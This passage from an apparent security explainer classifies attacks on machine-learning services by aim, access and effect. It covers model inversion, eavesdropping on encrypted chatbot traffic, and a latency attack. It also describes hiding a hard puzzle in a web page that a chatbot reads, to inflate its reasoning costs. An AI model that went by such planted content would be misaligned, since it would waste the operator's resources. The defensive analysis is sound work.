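The same variation could in principle support a latency attack. An attacker who made the model write text that the small model guesses badly would increase the number of rounds. With three guesses per round, the increase could be at most fourfold for a reply of a given length. The eavesdropper can learn from ordinary replies without causing this increase.

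### Four cases

The cases below test the classification where access, aim and effect don't all point the same way.

| Case | Aim | Access | Effect | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone downloads a face classifier and reconstructs a face from it | Learn what a person looks like | The model's parameters | Loss of privacy; no effect on any service | Train the model to reveal less, or don't release it |
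| Someone hides a difficult puzzle in a web page that a chatbot reads | Run up the owner's bill | The web page only | Long reasoning and higher costs | Limit the reasoning tokens |
| Someone reconstructs faces through an API and sends the queries too fast | Learn what people look like | Queries | Loss of privacy and a temporary slowdown | Limit queries to restore the service; reveal less in each answer |
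| Someone watches encrypted chatbot traffic | Identify a user's question | Network traffic | Loss of privacy; service runs normally | Hide packet sizes and timing |

The downloaded classifier is clearly a case of inversion, and the planted puzzle is a case of denial or cost harvesting. Neither attacker queries the victim's service, so query access can't define either category. The eavesdropper's attack is a privacy attack. It counts as inversion only if the term is broad enough to include recovering information about an input from the model's timing rather than its answers.

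The overloaded API is the hardest case to classify. Suppose the attacker uses black-box MIRROR against the service that has spare capacity for 400 requests per second. The 100,000 set-up queries don't depend on each other's answers, so the attacker sends them at 500 per second for 200 seconds. That exceeds the spare capacity by 100 requests per second, so by the end 20,000 requests are waiting and a new user waits 20 seconds.

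The slowdown does not help the inversion. At 300 queries per second, the attacker would finish in about five and a half minutes instead of just over three, get the same answers and leave the service running normally. A careful attacker would choose the slower rate, because an overload draws attention and delays the attacker's own answers.

Vassilev and colleagues define an availability attack as deliberate interference, so under their definition this overload is an accidental outage caused by a privacy attack. Google's definition of Denial of ML Service doesn't mention intent, so it covers the overload. Reconstructing the faces still doesn't count as denial of service, because it would have succeeded without the overload.

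The operator may never learn whether the overload was accidental or deliberate. MITRE notes that attackers may disrupt a system as cover for a confidentiality breach, and a flood of requests could keep staff busy while a slower series of inversion queries continued from other accounts. The operator should therefore investigate both the disruption and the possible breach. Blocking the fastest accounts might restore normal response times within a minute, but it wouldn't reveal what the attacker had already learned or stop the slower queries.
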